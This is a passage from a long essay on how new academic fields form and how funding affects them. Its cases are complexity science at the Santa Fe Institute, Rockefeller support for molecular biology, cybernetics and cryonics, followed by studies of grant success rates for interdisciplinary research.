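The founders also wanted to create a new science, and until the mid-1990s they worked on a general theory of complex systems. In 1995 the journalist John Horgan attacked the project in *Scientific American*. He quoted the biologist John Maynard Smith, who had visited twice and called the institute's simulations of life "basically a fact-free science". The trustees and scientific advisers responded by removing some people and officially giving up the general theory. Ellen Goldberg, a microbiologist who became president soon afterwards, told Dillon that many of the accusations were off-base, but that she understood why vague answers from some of the institute's scientists had frustrated journalists. An established discipline would have faced such criticism mostly from referees and rival professors. The institute depended on gifts and its public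 reputation, so a magazine article could do it more damage.

Since 2020 Li Vigni has argued that the institute failed to turn complexity into a discipline. His evidence comes from archives, about a dozen laboratory visits and 198 interviews with 170 people. Only six of the 115 complexity scientists he interviewed still wanted a separate discipline, and five of those six were entrepreneurs who raised money or built institutions for the field. The other complexity scientists described complexity as a way of thinking, a perspective or an umbrella.

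Li Vigni uses his idea of a scientific platform to explain why the field persists anyway. Many of its members are in a minority within their own disciplines, and the platform strengthens their position there. A geographer who builds mathematical models of cities, for example, may have colleagues who think such models leave out too much. Among complexity scientists she finds physicists and ecologists who use the same methods, and the grants and publications she gains with them help her defend her work in geography.

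In Li Vigni's interviews, a French geographer called complexity a "totem" that brought people together and said he felt no more a complexity scientist than a geographer. Researchers listed the label second, third or fourth on their CVs, but moved it to the front when it could attract money. A European Commission official had seen applicants claim ideas from complexity science that they did not have. But a German biophysicist said his group had kept the word out of a project's title because it was "too oversold". Funding can make a platform look larger than it is, because people who adopt a label for a grant can drop it when the grant ends.

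Li Vigni compares the platform with Scott Frickel's idea of an "interdiscipline", a hybrid field with deliberately loose boundaries. Frickel developed the idea from genetic toxicology, the study of how chemicals damage genes, in which geneticists kept control. Complexity science brings together many more specialties, and Li Vigni found few open conflicts between them. But physicists and computer scientists dominate the field, and they have usually applied their tools to other people's subjects. Solé, who also has a degree in biology, told Dillon that physics had helped him with biological questions but that biology had hardly changed how he did physics.

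Li Vigni interviewed most of these people in the 2010s, twenty years after the institute had given up its general theory. Anyone who had badly wanted a new discipline had time to leave before then, so we can infer little about what people hoped for in the 1980s from the small number who still wanted one. He also concentrated on Santa Fe and Paris, so he has less evidence about other centres.

### Was it a failure?

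The institute's defenders can reply that it has no departments because its founders never wanted any. Pines hoped for an institution "without fiefdoms" that would bring in people like the founders, but decades younger. By that standard it has done well, since scientists from many disciplines have kept coming back for forty years. Li Vigni accepts part of this argument. He thinks the loose ties between members are a strength because they give unusual researchers a place they would not otherwise have.

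This answers the criticism about departments but does not address the founders' other aims. Their plan included PhD students and forty chairs, which would have helped the field train and employ new researchers. According to Pines, they formally dropped the plan only after 1991, when it was clear that they could not pay for it. The institute is not accredited and grants no degrees (SHARE New Mexico, *Santa Fe Institute*).

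The Santa Fe Institute's main substitute for a degree is a summer school in complex systems, which began in 1988 and had taught more than a thousand students by 2010. The school serves much the same purpose as the behavioral economists' summer camp, but students from the camp could go on to posts in economics, while the school's graduates return to physics, biology or computer science, where work on complexity may count for little. A few universities offer master's degrees in complex systems, but PhD programs are rare, and none of these courses covers all the specialties grouped under that name.

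The number of complexity institutes, sixty or more, exaggerates the Santa Fe Institute's influence. Li Vigni describes some as close copies, often founded by someone who had held a post in Santa Fe or read the institute's publications. Others are older than the Santa Fe Institute, use the word "complex" mainly as a convenient label for a mixed group, or take it from a branch of physics that had used it since the 1970s. Researchers at some centres have never heard of the Santa Fe Institute or think little of it. The total stopped growing after about 2010, although the European Commission funded the field for several more years, and some centres have since closed.

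Copying Santa Fe's funding model can also go wrong. The New England Complex Systems Institute, founded in Massachusetts in 1996, likewise relied on private donors and some government money. Its revenue fell from $2.2 million in the year to June 2015 to $35,398 in the year to June 2025, when it owed $5.4 million and had almost no assets, according to ProPublica's *New England Complex Systems Institute Inc*. This is a single case, but it shows how much the model depends on repeatedly finding generous donors. Santa Fe had a Nobel laureate on its board and founders who could call almost any leading scientist in America.

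The specialties are better evidence that complexity science succeeded. In the 2000s a small group of physicists began forecasting epidemics with models of how people travel and meet. Public health specialists were at first reluctant to treat them as colleagues, but some of the physicists gained acceptance after their forecasts proved useful and they had spent time working with health officials. Geographers who model cities used complexity methods to renew a specialty that dates from the 1960s. Some experts on networks now hold central positions in physics and computer science. In each case the researchers made their careers in an existing discipline or profession, which judged their work by its own standards.

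More money might have let Santa Fe train its own PhDs, but it would not have solved the problem of where to employ them. Forty chairs would have filled within a few years. Unless other universities had created similar posts, later graduates would have applied to the same departments as Santa Fe's postdocs do now.

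## Molecular biology, cybernetics and the comparison of cases

Molecular biologists, who explain living things through molecules such as proteins and DNA, at first also had to find jobs in other disciplines' departments, but their field now has departments, degrees and journals of its own. Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, became a public craze in the 1950s but never gained a lasting home in American universities. Private American foundations supported both fields in their early years.

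### Warren Weaver's grants

Between 1913 and 1933 the Rockefeller charities spent $45 million on the natural and medical sciences. Nearly all of it went into buildings and endowments, mostly at a few leading universities, which then decided what research to do. The trustees preferred this because they feared critics would accuse a rich private foundation of dictating to scientists. But by the mid-1920s universities had grown so much that such gifts no longer gave the charities much influence. In 1928 the lawyer Raymond Fosdick reorganised the Rockefeller Foundation so that it could support research directly.

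Warren Weaver, a mathematician from the University of Wisconsin, took over the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences division in 1932 and wanted to bring the instruments and methods of physics and chemistry into biology. In *The Management of Science* (1976), which draws on the foundation's archives, the historian Robert Kohler points out that biologists already knew the idea well and that the foundation could have chosen another subject. Weaver's predecessor had proposed basic research for agriculture and forestry. Weaver's own first plan also covered the earth, the atmosphere and the structure of matter, until the foundation's president cut most of it.

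When the Depression reduced its income, the foundation suspended its large grants to universities and its scattered small grants to individuals. That left Weaver with medium-sized grants for particular projects, of about $6,700 a year, usually for three years. He first saw these as a temporary compromise but soon preferred them, because they let him choose the scientists and sometimes influence the work, while the universities paid the overheads.

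A typical grant paid for applying a physical technique to a biological question. Niels Bohr, George von Hevesy and August Krogh used theirs to study the body with radioactive isotopes, which scientists can trace through living tissue. Theodor Svedberg developed the ultracentrifuge, which spins a solution so fast that large molecules such as proteins separate out. By the end of 1934 Weaver had picked 39 projects, which at the usual rate would have cost about $260,000 a year.

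Some experts the trustees consulted that year objected. Simon Flexner, director of the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research, thought grants for topics the foundation chose would tempt scientists away from the questions that interested them. He also found it odd that mathematicians and physicists should steer biology. Fosdick, who ran the review, admitted that a foundation's money gives it the power to set intellectual fashions. He kept the programme anyway and told the officers to be tactful.

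Weaver reported in the Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1958* that his programme appropriated $88.3 million from 1932 to the end of 1958. Of this, $48.9 million went to experimental biology and most of the rest to agriculture. Biology therefore received about $1.8 million a year, more than five times what Russell Sage spent annually on behavioral economics, even before adjusting for inflation. Research grants made up 62.5% of the $88.3 million and fellowships 13.5%. Endowments and buildings, the earlier priorities, together received 7.6%.

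Weaver's grants changed who did biochemistry. He thought outsiders were doing the most promising work in the subject, so he gave most of his biochemistry grants to physicists, chemists, physiologists and mathematicians. By the late 1930s a younger generation of biochemists knew how to use isotopes and the ultracentrifuge, and many of them had come through the programme. Biochemistry was an established discipline, with posts for them to fill.

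In 1938 Weaver called biophysics "an orphan subject" and reported that able young physicists hesitated to enter it because they saw too little chance of a permanent job. The foundation was unwilling to endow the chairs, build the laboratories and train the recruits that the field needed. Weaver was giving the same kind of grant in biochemistry and biophysics at the same time, and the grants did more in biochemistry, where departments could hire people. Hiring may not explain the whole difference, since Weaver also judged biochemistry to be the more promising science.

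According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the biology programme ran from 1933 to 1951, and Weaver planned the foundation's exit. By the 1950s government and industry were funding molecular biology on a larger scale, and he urged the foundation to move on to agriculture. Molecular biologists therefore had several richer funders when the foundation withdrew.

### Did Rockefeller create molecular biology?

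Donors tend to give the Rockefeller Foundation most of the credit for molecular biology. The Philanthropy Roundtable, an American association of donors, writes in *Rockefeller Foundation Establishes Molecular Biology* that the foundation established the field "almost singlehandedly".

The historian Pnina Abir-Am rejected this view in 1982. *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología* (García Deister, 2011) summarises her argument. Abir-Am accepted that the Rockefeller Foundation sped up the spread of physical and chemical techniques through biology, but she thought a discipline was more than a set of techniques. Molecular biology became a discipline in the 1960s, she argued, because physicists and biologists had reached a new balance of power, and the foundation's contribution to that balance was more apparent than real. She described physics as having colonised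 biology. The foundation was one of the steadiest sources of money between 1930 and 1960, but it does not follow that its money built the discipline.

Four historians published replies. John Fuerst argued that physics had given biologists their problems as well as their techniques. Edward Yoxen argued that the foundation, by organising its grants around certain problems, had changed what counted as an explanation in biology. If they are right, the foundation did more than supply instruments. García Deister questions an assumption behind these replies, that the foundation had identified the field's fundamental problems in advance. Historians often present François Jacob and Jacques Monod's discovery of how bacteria switch genes on and off, published in 1961, as the solution to such a problem. She thinks this reads the later discipline back into its past.

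Fifteen of the eighteen Nobel Prizes for molecular biology between 1954 and 1965 went to people whom the foundation had funded, on average more than nineteen years earlier. This is good evidence that Weaver could choose good scientists, but weaker evidence that they needed his funding. Bohr, Krogh and Svedberg, whom he also funded, had won Nobel Prizes in the 1920s, before his programme began, and could probably have found money elsewhere.

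Weaver was more cautious than his admirers about what his grants had achieved. In 1936 he reported that a considerable part of the money had increased the amount of research without changing its nature or quality. In 1958 he described each research grant as "an experiment without a control", because nobody can know what would have happened without it.

Part of the disagreement is about what molecular biology is. In a letter to Francis Crick, Weaver (1965) disputed an article by V. R. Potter, a cancer researcher who had credited the field's growth to money freed by the end of the polio programme and to rising support for cancer research. Potter dated the modern era from 1944, or really from 1950. Weaver thought the field had been "discernible as a discipline in the mid-thirties", because he defined it as the use of physical techniques on basic biological problems, which also fairly describes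 his own programme. Another biologist had told him the field was mainly about the molecular basis of heredity. On that narrower definition, most of its growth came after the war, when governments were paying for it.

Abir-Am's distinction fits the evidence best. The foundation paid for tools and for movement between disciplines in the 1930s, when few others would. One of its fellowships brought Max Delbrück, who led the phage group that Mullins studied, to the United States. The departments came later, when the foundation was no longer the main funder.

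### Cybernetics and the Macy conferences

In 1946 the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, a medical charity in New York, began funding a series of conferences on what became known as cybernetics. Mathematicians, engineers, physiologists, psychiatrists and anthropologists met to discuss feedback. The usual example of feedback is a thermostat, which measures a room's temperature, compares it with a target, and turns the heating on or off to close the gap. Many participants thought that nerves, minds and societies might regulate themselves in a similar way. The mathematician Norbert Wiener named the subject in his 1948 book *Cybernetics*, and the last conference took place in 1953.

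The historian Ronald Kline traces what happened next in *The Cybernetics Moment* (2015). According to *Information, cybernetics and the second industrial revolution*, a review of the book, Kline describes a craze for cybernetics in the 1950s and a decline in the 1960s, after which people became excited about information instead.

Kline's main explanation is that cybernetics was too many things. In his account, as summarised in *A Coming of (Information) Age Story* in Issues in Science and Technology, it was a research field and a theory of automatic control, but also a philosophy, a fad and a fashionable word. A department head could not easily tell what a cyberneticist could teach. Scholars took whichever version suited them. Herbert Simon, George Miller, the political scientist Karl Deutsch and the sociologist Talcott Parsons all built cybernetic models and made their careers in established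 social sciences.

According to the review of Kline's book in Technology and Society, his evidence shows that support from private foundations and the NSF was critical in deciding which new disciplines formed. The Macy Foundation paid for discussions among researchers, as Sloan later did in cognitive science, and most of the participants returned to the jobs they already had. The American Society for Cybernetics was not founded until 1964, eleven years after the last Macy conference, when cybernetics was already losing prestige.

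The reviewer of Kline's history of cybernetics in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016) concludes that cybernetics has largely vanished as an independent discipline. He also finds that Kline has trouble keeping to one story line because so many disciplines and institutions were involved. The same variety may have made it hard for the field's founders to keep to a common direction.

The Soviet case is a useful check on this explanation. Institutes of Cybernetics opened in Tallinn and Kyiv in the early 1960s, although they worked largely on computing. A vague and ambitious subject could evidently get buildings and salaries if a government chose to fund it.

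### Cryonics and nanotechnology

Publicity did worse damage in two much smaller fields covered by *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017). Luke Muehlhauser wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, which had recently begun to support research on risks from advanced AI and wanted lessons about how to help a young field grow. He chose new fields and movements that resembled AI risk research as the funder saw it in mid-2016, and for which good histories existed. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly and the others quickly.

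Molecular nanotechnology, which Eric Drexler popularised in the 1980s, is the proposal to build tiny machines that assemble objects atom by atom. Cryonics is the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future doctors will be able to revive them. Both have had steady advocates for decades but have attracted little scientific attention. When the US government put its nanotechnology programme into law in 2003, it largely left Drexler out, and the money went to more feasible work in chemistry and materials science. Only about 250 people had been cryonically preserved by the time Muehlhauser wrote.

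Muehlhauser noticed that the advocates had made the same two mistakes. They courted a popular audience before doing much technical work, and they were dismissive of scientists in the closest fields. Chemists and cryobiologists (who study the effects of cold on living tissue) resented the attention the advocates received, and some wrongly suspected that it had brought in large sums of money. Some of these scientists then tried to exclude the advocates.

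The campaign against cryonics went furthest. Cryobiologists called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue. The cryobiologists' professional society changed its bylaws to keep cryonicists out. Cryobiologists also threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, so the cryonicists had to build their own. Most of this comes from a history by Mike Darwin, himself a cryonicist, which Muehlhauser warns may be biased.

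Both fields may have stayed small because their central claims were doubtful. Muehlhauser acknowledges this possibility, and he is very unsure whether the quarrels made any difference. Behavioral economists also faced hostility, but they answered in economics journals with evidence that economists could check. Nobody has revived a frozen person or built Drexler's machines, so advocates of those fields had no comparable evidence to offer.

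Two of Muehlhauser's other cases grew quickly. One was bioethics. Doctors had neglected medical ethics, and philosophers and theologians took it up. In 1972 none of the 94 US medical schools that answered a survey required a course in it, but by 1984, 84% of schools did. Muehlhauser puts the early funding of bioethics at $10–20 million and thinks the field would have grown much more slowly without it, though he adds that the funders were lucky.

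Law and economics, which uses economics to analyse legal rules, met resistance, but its scholars could find jobs in law schools. Henry Manne, a law professor, ran courses in economics for other law professors, and the conservative Olin Foundation paid for economics students to take law degrees. Sixteen of the foundation's 33 fellows found academic posts, mostly in law schools.

Muehlhauser concludes that the obvious methods of building a field, such as workshops, fellowships and professorships, have often worked. His employer was about to use these methods, so it had reason to welcome the conclusion. He didn't compare the fields that received such help with similar ones that did not, and almost anyone who starts a field will try at least one of these methods, so his finding gives a funder little evidence of how likely they are to work.

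### Five fields side by side

The table sets molecular biology and cybernetics beside the three fields whose histories came earlier.

| Field | Main funder and length of commitment | Who hired the graduates | Where they published | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive science | Sloan, for several years from the late 1970s | Mostly psychology, linguistics and computer science departments | The field's own journals and those of the older disciplines | A platform on which psychologists predominate |
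| Behavioral economics | Sloan and Russell Sage, from 1983 to 1992, then Russell Sage alone on a smaller scale until 2013 | Economics departments and business schools | Leading economics journals | Absorption into economics |
| Complexity science | Private donors and US agencies, since 1984 | Physics, computer science, biology and other departments | Mostly journals of the members' own disciplines | A platform with sixty or more institutes |
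| Molecular biology | Rockefeller, from 1933 to 1951, then governments | Biochemistry, genetics and other biology departments, later its own | Existing journals, then also its own | A discipline whose methods also spread through biology |
| Cybernetics (United States) | Macy, from 1946 to 1953 | Departments in the members' own disciplines | Conference proceedings, books and journals of other disciplines | No lasting home, though its ideas survive elsewhere |

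Long commitments do not guarantee success, though the two seem to go together in several cases. Rockefeller supported molecular biology for eighteen years and Russell Sage stayed with behavioral economics for nearly thirty, while Macy paid for seven years of meetings and Sloan soon lost interest in cognitive science. But the Santa Fe Institute has found donors for four decades without producing a discipline. Funders also stay longer with fields that are doing well. The Rockefeller trustees were delighted with Weaver's programme when they reviewed it in 1938, so it lasted partly because it was making progress.

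The fields' outcomes match the kind of employer more closely. Economics departments could treat behavioral economists as specialists in finance or labour, and biochemistry departments could use people who understood isotopes. Both had posts to fill and wanted the new skills for their existing work. Cybernetics and complexity science offered general ideas that might apply to anything, so any one department had more trouble seeing why it should hire for them.

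Cognitive science fits this pattern awkwardly. Psychology departments hired many of its graduates, yet Núñez and his colleagues judged that the field had failed. It may differ from behavioral economics less than the table implies, since psychologists adopted computer models much as economists adopted loss aversion. If a field succeeds by changing an older discipline, then cognitive science succeeded.

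Molecular biology also shows that a hybrid field can eventually become independent of the disciplines that first housed it. Its researchers first found jobs across several biological disciplines, and complexity scientists are still in roughly that position. After the war, American government agencies greatly increased their spending on biology, and universities could create new posts without cutting existing ones. No comparable expansion followed the founding of the Santa Fe Institute. The timing of the postwar growth may have mattered more than anything Weaver did, although his grantees were well placed to benefit from it.

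Where researchers published explains less of the outcome. Publishing in *Econometrica* helped Kahneman and Tversky, but cyberneticians and complexity scientists also published in established journals, which advanced their careers without building a field. Cognitive science's own journal did not make the field independent, because psychologists could write for it too.

Early fame seems to have hurt cybernetics, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, and complexity science suffered when a journalist attacked it. By contrast, behavioral economists avoided policy for years, and molecular biologists worked for two decades before most people had heard of DNA. But publicity also helped the Santa Fe Institute find the donors who keep it open. Broad claims attract the public and irritate specialists, so the harm may come from promising too much rather than from fame itself.

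### What five cases cannot prove

With so few fields, some patterns are bound to appear by chance. Count behavioral economics and molecular biology as successes and the other three fields as failures. Now imagine a trait that has nothing to do with success, such as whether the founder played the piano, and suppose that each field has an even chance of having it. The chance that both successes have the trait and all three failures lack it is one in 32. A historian who checks twenty such traits has about a 47% chance of finding at least one perfect match:

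$$1 - \left(\tfrac{31}{32}\right)^{20} \approx 0.47$$

The historian will usually be able to think of a reason why the matching trait mattered.

The five cases are also not independent. Miller and Simon appear in the histories of both cybernetics and cognitive science, and Simon also appears in that of behavioral economics. Sloan funded two of the fields, and Wanner brought his knowledge of one to the other. Some ideas about self-organising systems passed from cybernetics to complexity science. Because the fields share so many people, funders and ideas, they provide less evidence than five unrelated fields would.

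All five cases also depended heavily on American foundations in the middle and later twentieth century, when universities were larger and richer than before. The table has survivorship bias because even its failures are famous, so it can't show how often foundations succeed or whether any type of support makes success more likely.

A single case can disprove a sweeping claim. Complexity science, if historians have described it correctly, shows that decades of funding don't always produce a discipline. Cases can also suggest where to look for better evidence. Weaver's programme covered biochemistry, genetics, embryology, nutrition, biophysics and several other subjects under one officer, and its grant files survive. A study of all those subjects, including the ones that never flourished, would be better evidence about the effects of funding than another history of a famous success, though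 it would still have to account for Weaver having given the most money to the sciences he expected to do best.

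## What grant records show

Case histories are mostly about people who got funded. Public grant agencies keep rejected proposals as well as funded ones, so researchers can compare thousands of each to see whether mixing disciplines lowers an applicant's chances.

### Measuring the distance between disciplines

*Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, 2016) covers all 18,476 proposals submitted to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme between 2010 and 2014. The programme is well suited to comparing interdisciplinary and other proposals because scholars from almost every discipline, including the arts, compete in the same annual round. About 15–20% of proposals succeed.

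Applicants choose from 1,238 research fields and state what percentage of the project belongs to each. The fields form a tree. Phylogeny, the study of how species are related, is one of 12 fields in the evolutionary biology group, which is one of nine groups in the biological sciences. Bromham and her co-authors borrowed a measure that ecologists use to compare the variety of species in different places. By this measure, three distantly related species are more diverse than three kinds of beetle, and a project that combines distant fields is more diverse than one that combines closely related fields.

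The resulting score, interdisciplinary distance, runs from 0 for a proposal in a single field to 1 for a proposal divided evenly between fields that are as far apart as possible. For a proposal in two fields, the formula reduces to:

$$D = 4\,p_1\,p_2\,d$$

Here *D* is the interdisciplinary distance, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two fields' shares of the project, and *d* is how far apart they are on the tree, from 0 to 1.

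Suppose for simplicity that every field is four equal steps from the root of the tree, passing through its group, its division and a broader domain. Two fields in the same group are one step out of four from their common branch, so *d* is 0.25. A project split equally between phylogeny and another field of evolutionary biology scores 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.25. If it is split equally between phylogeny and a field in the creative arts, *d* and the score are both 1. If the arts make up only 20% of that project, it scores 4 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.64.

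Bromham and her co-authors then fitted a curve for the chance of success, *P*:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{1.355 + 0.403D}}$$

| Proposal | Interdisciplinary distance | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| One field | 0 | 20.5% |
| Two close fields, half each | 0.25 | 18.9% |
| Two distant fields, 80% and 20% | 0.64 | 16.6% |
| Two distant fields, half each | 1 | 14.7% |

The most interdisciplinary proposals therefore succeeded about one time in seven, compared with one in five for single-field proposals. The difference adds up over a career. If each attempt is independent, someone who applies three times has a 50% chance of at least one grant at the higher rate and a 38% chance at the lower.

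The penalty remained after Bromham and colleagues adjusted for the year, the number of fields listed, the main field, the number of investigators and the type of university. Proposals with more investigators did slightly better, so large teams do not explain the penalty. Proposals with words such as "interdisciplinary" in their titles or summaries also did worse.

Applicants from nearly all the fields had lower success rates when their proposals mixed fields. Differences in success rates between fields can't explain this. If a mixed proposal's chances simply fell between those of its fields, applicants from fields with lower success rates would have gained by mixing.

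### Weak proposals or the wrong reviewers?

Grant records show who won funding but not why. Bromham and her co-authors suggest that panels may lack reviewers who understand every part of an interdisciplinary proposal, and that such proposals may also be worse on average. Gabriele Bammer, a population health researcher at the same university, takes both possibilities seriously in *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded?* She illustrates the first with her own research on whether doctors should prescribe heroin to people dependent on it. Her team had to estimate the number of users, weigh the ethics, predict the effect on the illegal market and answer the police, who worried about a "honeypot effect". Only the economists' part was new in its own discipline. A demographer reviewing the proposal might have thought the population estimate routine, although the project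 depended on it.

Dan Sperber's experience fits the second possibility. Sperber, an anthropologist, sat on a panel for interdisciplinary grants and thought that many truly hybrid proposals were less well worked out. Bammer's remedy is for interdisciplinary researchers to organise and set their own standards. Without standards, a panel cannot easily tell a poor hybrid proposal from a good one that it doesn't understand.

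A year later the funder reported almost no gap in success rates. In *Interdisciplinary projects*, a written reply to Senator Kim Carr, the Australian Research Council described what it had done about the findings. It said it had published a statement of support for interdisciplinary research, recruited reviewers with interdisciplinary experience, and let applicants mark their proposals as interdisciplinary. In 2017 the marked proposals succeeded 18.5% of the time, compared with 18.7% for all proposals.

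These figures do not show that the penalty had gone. They cover all the Council's schemes, whereas the earlier study covered one. "All proposals" also includes the interdisciplinary ones, which hides some of the gap. The Council reported that 59% of the projects it funded that year were marked as interdisciplinary, which implies that the remaining proposals succeeded about 19.0% of the time. That is still a gap of only half a percentage point, but most applicants claim the label, and it covers biologists who combine two neighbouring specialties as well as those who work with artists. Applicants who knew that the Council wanted interdisciplinary research also had a reason to use the label. The Council's reforms may have worked, but showing that would require repeating the original calculation.

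### Researchers who win more later

The results from Britain appear to be the opposite. Sun and colleagues (2021) analysed 44,419 grants that the seven UK research councils awarded between 2006 and 2018. Each council funds its own group of disciplines, such as medicine, engineering or the arts. They counted researchers as interdisciplinary if at least two councils had funded them, and as specialists if only one had.

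They matched each interdisciplinary researcher with a specialist whose university had a similar amount of funding and who had won a similar number of grants, of similar value, length and team size. Across 958 pairs, the two groups published about the same number of papers from their grants, but the interdisciplinary researchers' papers received fewer citations in their first five years. The gap was about three or four places on a scale of 100.

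Sun and colleagues also matched 709 pairs of researchers on their records from 2006 to 2010, this time including publications and citations, and followed them until 2018. The interdisciplinary researchers later won about 0.23 more grants each, and their grants ranked about three places higher in value. These advantages are modest, but opposite in direction to the Australian penalty.

Timing may partly explain the early shortfall in citations. *Delayed Impact of Interdisciplinary Research* (2022) reports that interdisciplinary papers take longer on average to reach their citation peak, so a five-year count misses more of their eventual influence. Those later citations won't help a young researcher like Ruth, the hypothetical cognitive scientist, whose tenure committee will decide before the peak.

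The British and Australian results can both be true, because the researchers counted different things.

| | Australia | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers compared | Proposals | People |
| What counted as interdisciplinary | Distant fields in one proposal | Grants from more than one council |
| Outcome | Chance that a proposal succeeds | Number and value of grants won |
| Rejected proposals in the data | Yes | No |

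A researcher with a lower success rate can still win more grants by applying more often. At the Australian rates, a specialist can expect about one grant from five applications, while someone with the most interdisciplinary proposals can expect about one from seven. Sun and colleagues accept this possibility but think it more likely that interdisciplinary researchers become better at attracting money.

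Their definition also counts people who never wrote a proposal that mixed disciplines. A chemist might win a grant from the engineering council for work on batteries and later one from the medical council for work on drugs. Both proposals could fall within one discipline, and she would have two places to apply while a specialist had one. So an advantage for people with several funders does not imply an advantage for proposals that mix disciplines.

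Persistence could produce the same pattern. Most UK council schemes require applicants to hold a permanent post, so the data leave out everyone who failed to get one, and people with mixed training may be more likely to leave research early. Sun and colleagues argue that this is not a limitation because everyone in both groups is a survivor, but selection may have been stricter for one group. Suppose 100 specialists and 100 interdisciplinary researchers start out equally able, and the most determined half of the specialists and the most determined quarter of the others get permanent posts. The 25 remaining interdisciplinary researchers would be more determined on average than the 50 specialists and would probably win more grants, even though mixing disciplines had made success harder. Matching people on their later records can reduce this problem but not remove it.

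### Are panels biased against diverse teams?

A panel that rejects more interdisciplinary proposals may be fair, since those projects might turn out worse. *Evaluation in Research Funding Agencies* (Banal-Estañol, Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo, 2019) therefore compares grant decisions with the results of funded projects. It defines a funder as biased against a type of team if such teams are less likely to win a grant but more likely to do well with one.

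Three economists studied 17,835 applications to the UK's engineering and physical sciences council between 1996 and 2007, from teams that included engineers at 40 universities. The council funded 34% of them. The economists measured a team's diversity by which fields its members had published in, whether they did basic or applied research, where they had taken their PhDs, and how much their citation records differed. By most of these measures, diverse teams won grants less often. A leader who had published evenly across several fields was at a disadvantage, but one with a main field and a few papers elsewhere was not.

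To measure success, they traced 963 papers that acknowledged grants from 2005 to 2007 and called a project successful if its citations put it in the top quarter. Teams did better when the other members had published in fields that the leader had not, and when members had trained at other universities. Some other kinds of diversity made no clear difference. Mixing basic and applied researchers, for example, lowered a team's chances of a grant but had no significant effect on its results. The evidence of bias against diverse teams is therefore good for some kinds of diversity and weak for others.

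The comparison can't include projects that never got a grant, because nobody can observe their results. If panels demand more of diverse teams, the ones they fund will be unusually good and will outperform other funded teams, even if diverse teams in general are no better. Banal-Estañol and his co-authors tried to correct for this by using the share of requested money that the council awarded in each quarter of the year. A generous quarter raises a team's chance of a grant but shouldn't affect the quality of its research, as long as teams don't save their weaker proposals for generous quarters. Even if the correction fails, a higher bar for diverse teams would still be a kind of unfairness.

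The penalty for diverse teams shrank, and often vanished, when a full professor led them. Diverse teams led by professors did not produce better results than those led by others, so panels seem to have been relying on the professor's reputation. Ruth's easiest way to get a hybrid project past such a panel would be to have a professor lead it, though the grant would then go on the professor's record. Behavioral economics got similar help from the established economists on its Roundtable.

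Banal-Estañol and colleagues also describe an experiment by Boudreau and others at a US medical school, in which reviewers did not know who the applicants were. Proposals that combined topics in ways new to the literature received lower scores. The applicants' reputations cannot explain that result, but the experiment does not show whether the new combinations were good ideas.

How much interdisciplinarity hurts an individual applicant's chances depends on how one measures it. In a 2016 draft of their study, *Key success drivers in public research grants*, the same three economists reported that interdisciplinary researchers were neither more nor less likely to win a grant, although new teams and people with PhDs from other universities were less likely to win one. *Evaluating interdisciplinary research*, a later article, attributes part of the disagreement in the literature to differences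 in measurement. Some studies use the fields that applicants choose for themselves, while others use where the researchers have published before or what their papers cite.

### Disciplinary grants for interdisciplinary papers

*Interdisciplinary Papers Supported by Disciplinary Grants Garner Deep and Broad Scientific Impact* (Park, Maity and colleagues, 2026) suggests that special grants for interdisciplinary work do less than funders might hope. Park and colleagues linked 350,000 grants from 164 agencies in 26 countries to 1.3 million papers that acknowledged them between 1985 and 2009, and scored both the grants and the papers for how interdisciplinary they were.

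Interdisciplinary grants tended to lead to interdisciplinary papers, and interdisciplinary papers were generally well cited. But these grants produced fewer papers than disciplinary grants did, and their interdisciplinary papers had substantially less impact than those supported by disciplinary grants. Highly interdisciplinary papers from deeply disciplinary grants were the most successful, receiving far more than their share of citations both in their core disciplines and outside them. The advantage was larger when several disciplinary grants supported the same work.

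Park and colleagues conclude that interdisciplinary research needs deep disciplinary expertise. Kahneman and Tversky are consistent with this, since they knew psychology thoroughly before they wrote for economists. Another possible explanation is that disciplinary grants go to stronger researchers, who would write better papers on any grant. A researcher with a disciplinary grant can also wait until an unexpected link to another subject looks promising before pursuing it, whereas someone with an interdisciplinary grant has promised to pursue the link whether or not it works. The two grants would then lead to different papers even if they went to the same person.

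Citations are also a poor guide to whether a field will last. A disciplinary grant pays someone who already belongs to a department, and the resulting paper strengthens that person's case for promotion there. This helps good ideas spread but does little to create posts for people trained across disciplines. A funder who wants a new field could reasonably spend money differently from one who wants interdisciplinary results.

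### Funding people instead of projects

Some funders avoid judging the mixture of disciplines in a proposal by choosing people and letting them decide what to work on. The best-known test of this approach is *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), which compared biomedical scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American charity, with those who relied on grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

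HHMI appoints investigators for several years at a time, tolerates early failure, rewards long-term success and lets them change direction. NIH grants usually pay for a specified project, have shorter review cycles and are harder to renew after a failure. A scientist who must show results in three years has good reason to propose something she already expects to work instead of a riskier idea.

HHMI picks exceptional people, who might have done well anyway, so Azoulay and his co-authors compared 73 investigators appointed in the mid-1990s with nearly 400 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They gave more weight to the prizewinners whose earlier records most resembled the HHMI group's, and compared how much each group's output changed. For example, if HHMI scientists went from 10 papers to 16 while similar prizewinners went from 10 to 13, they would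 attribute 3 of the 6 extra papers to the appointment.

HHMI investigator appointments raised the number of papers by an estimated 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. The investigators also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least successful earlier work, after adjusting for the papers' ages. An increase in both hits and flops is what one would expect if the scientists were taking bigger risks. Their research topics also moved further from their earlier work.

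The study cannot show which feature of the appointments mattered, because investigators received longer support, more freedom, expert feedback and generous funding together. HHMI may also have noticed promise that did not yet show in scientists' publications, which matching on past records would miss.

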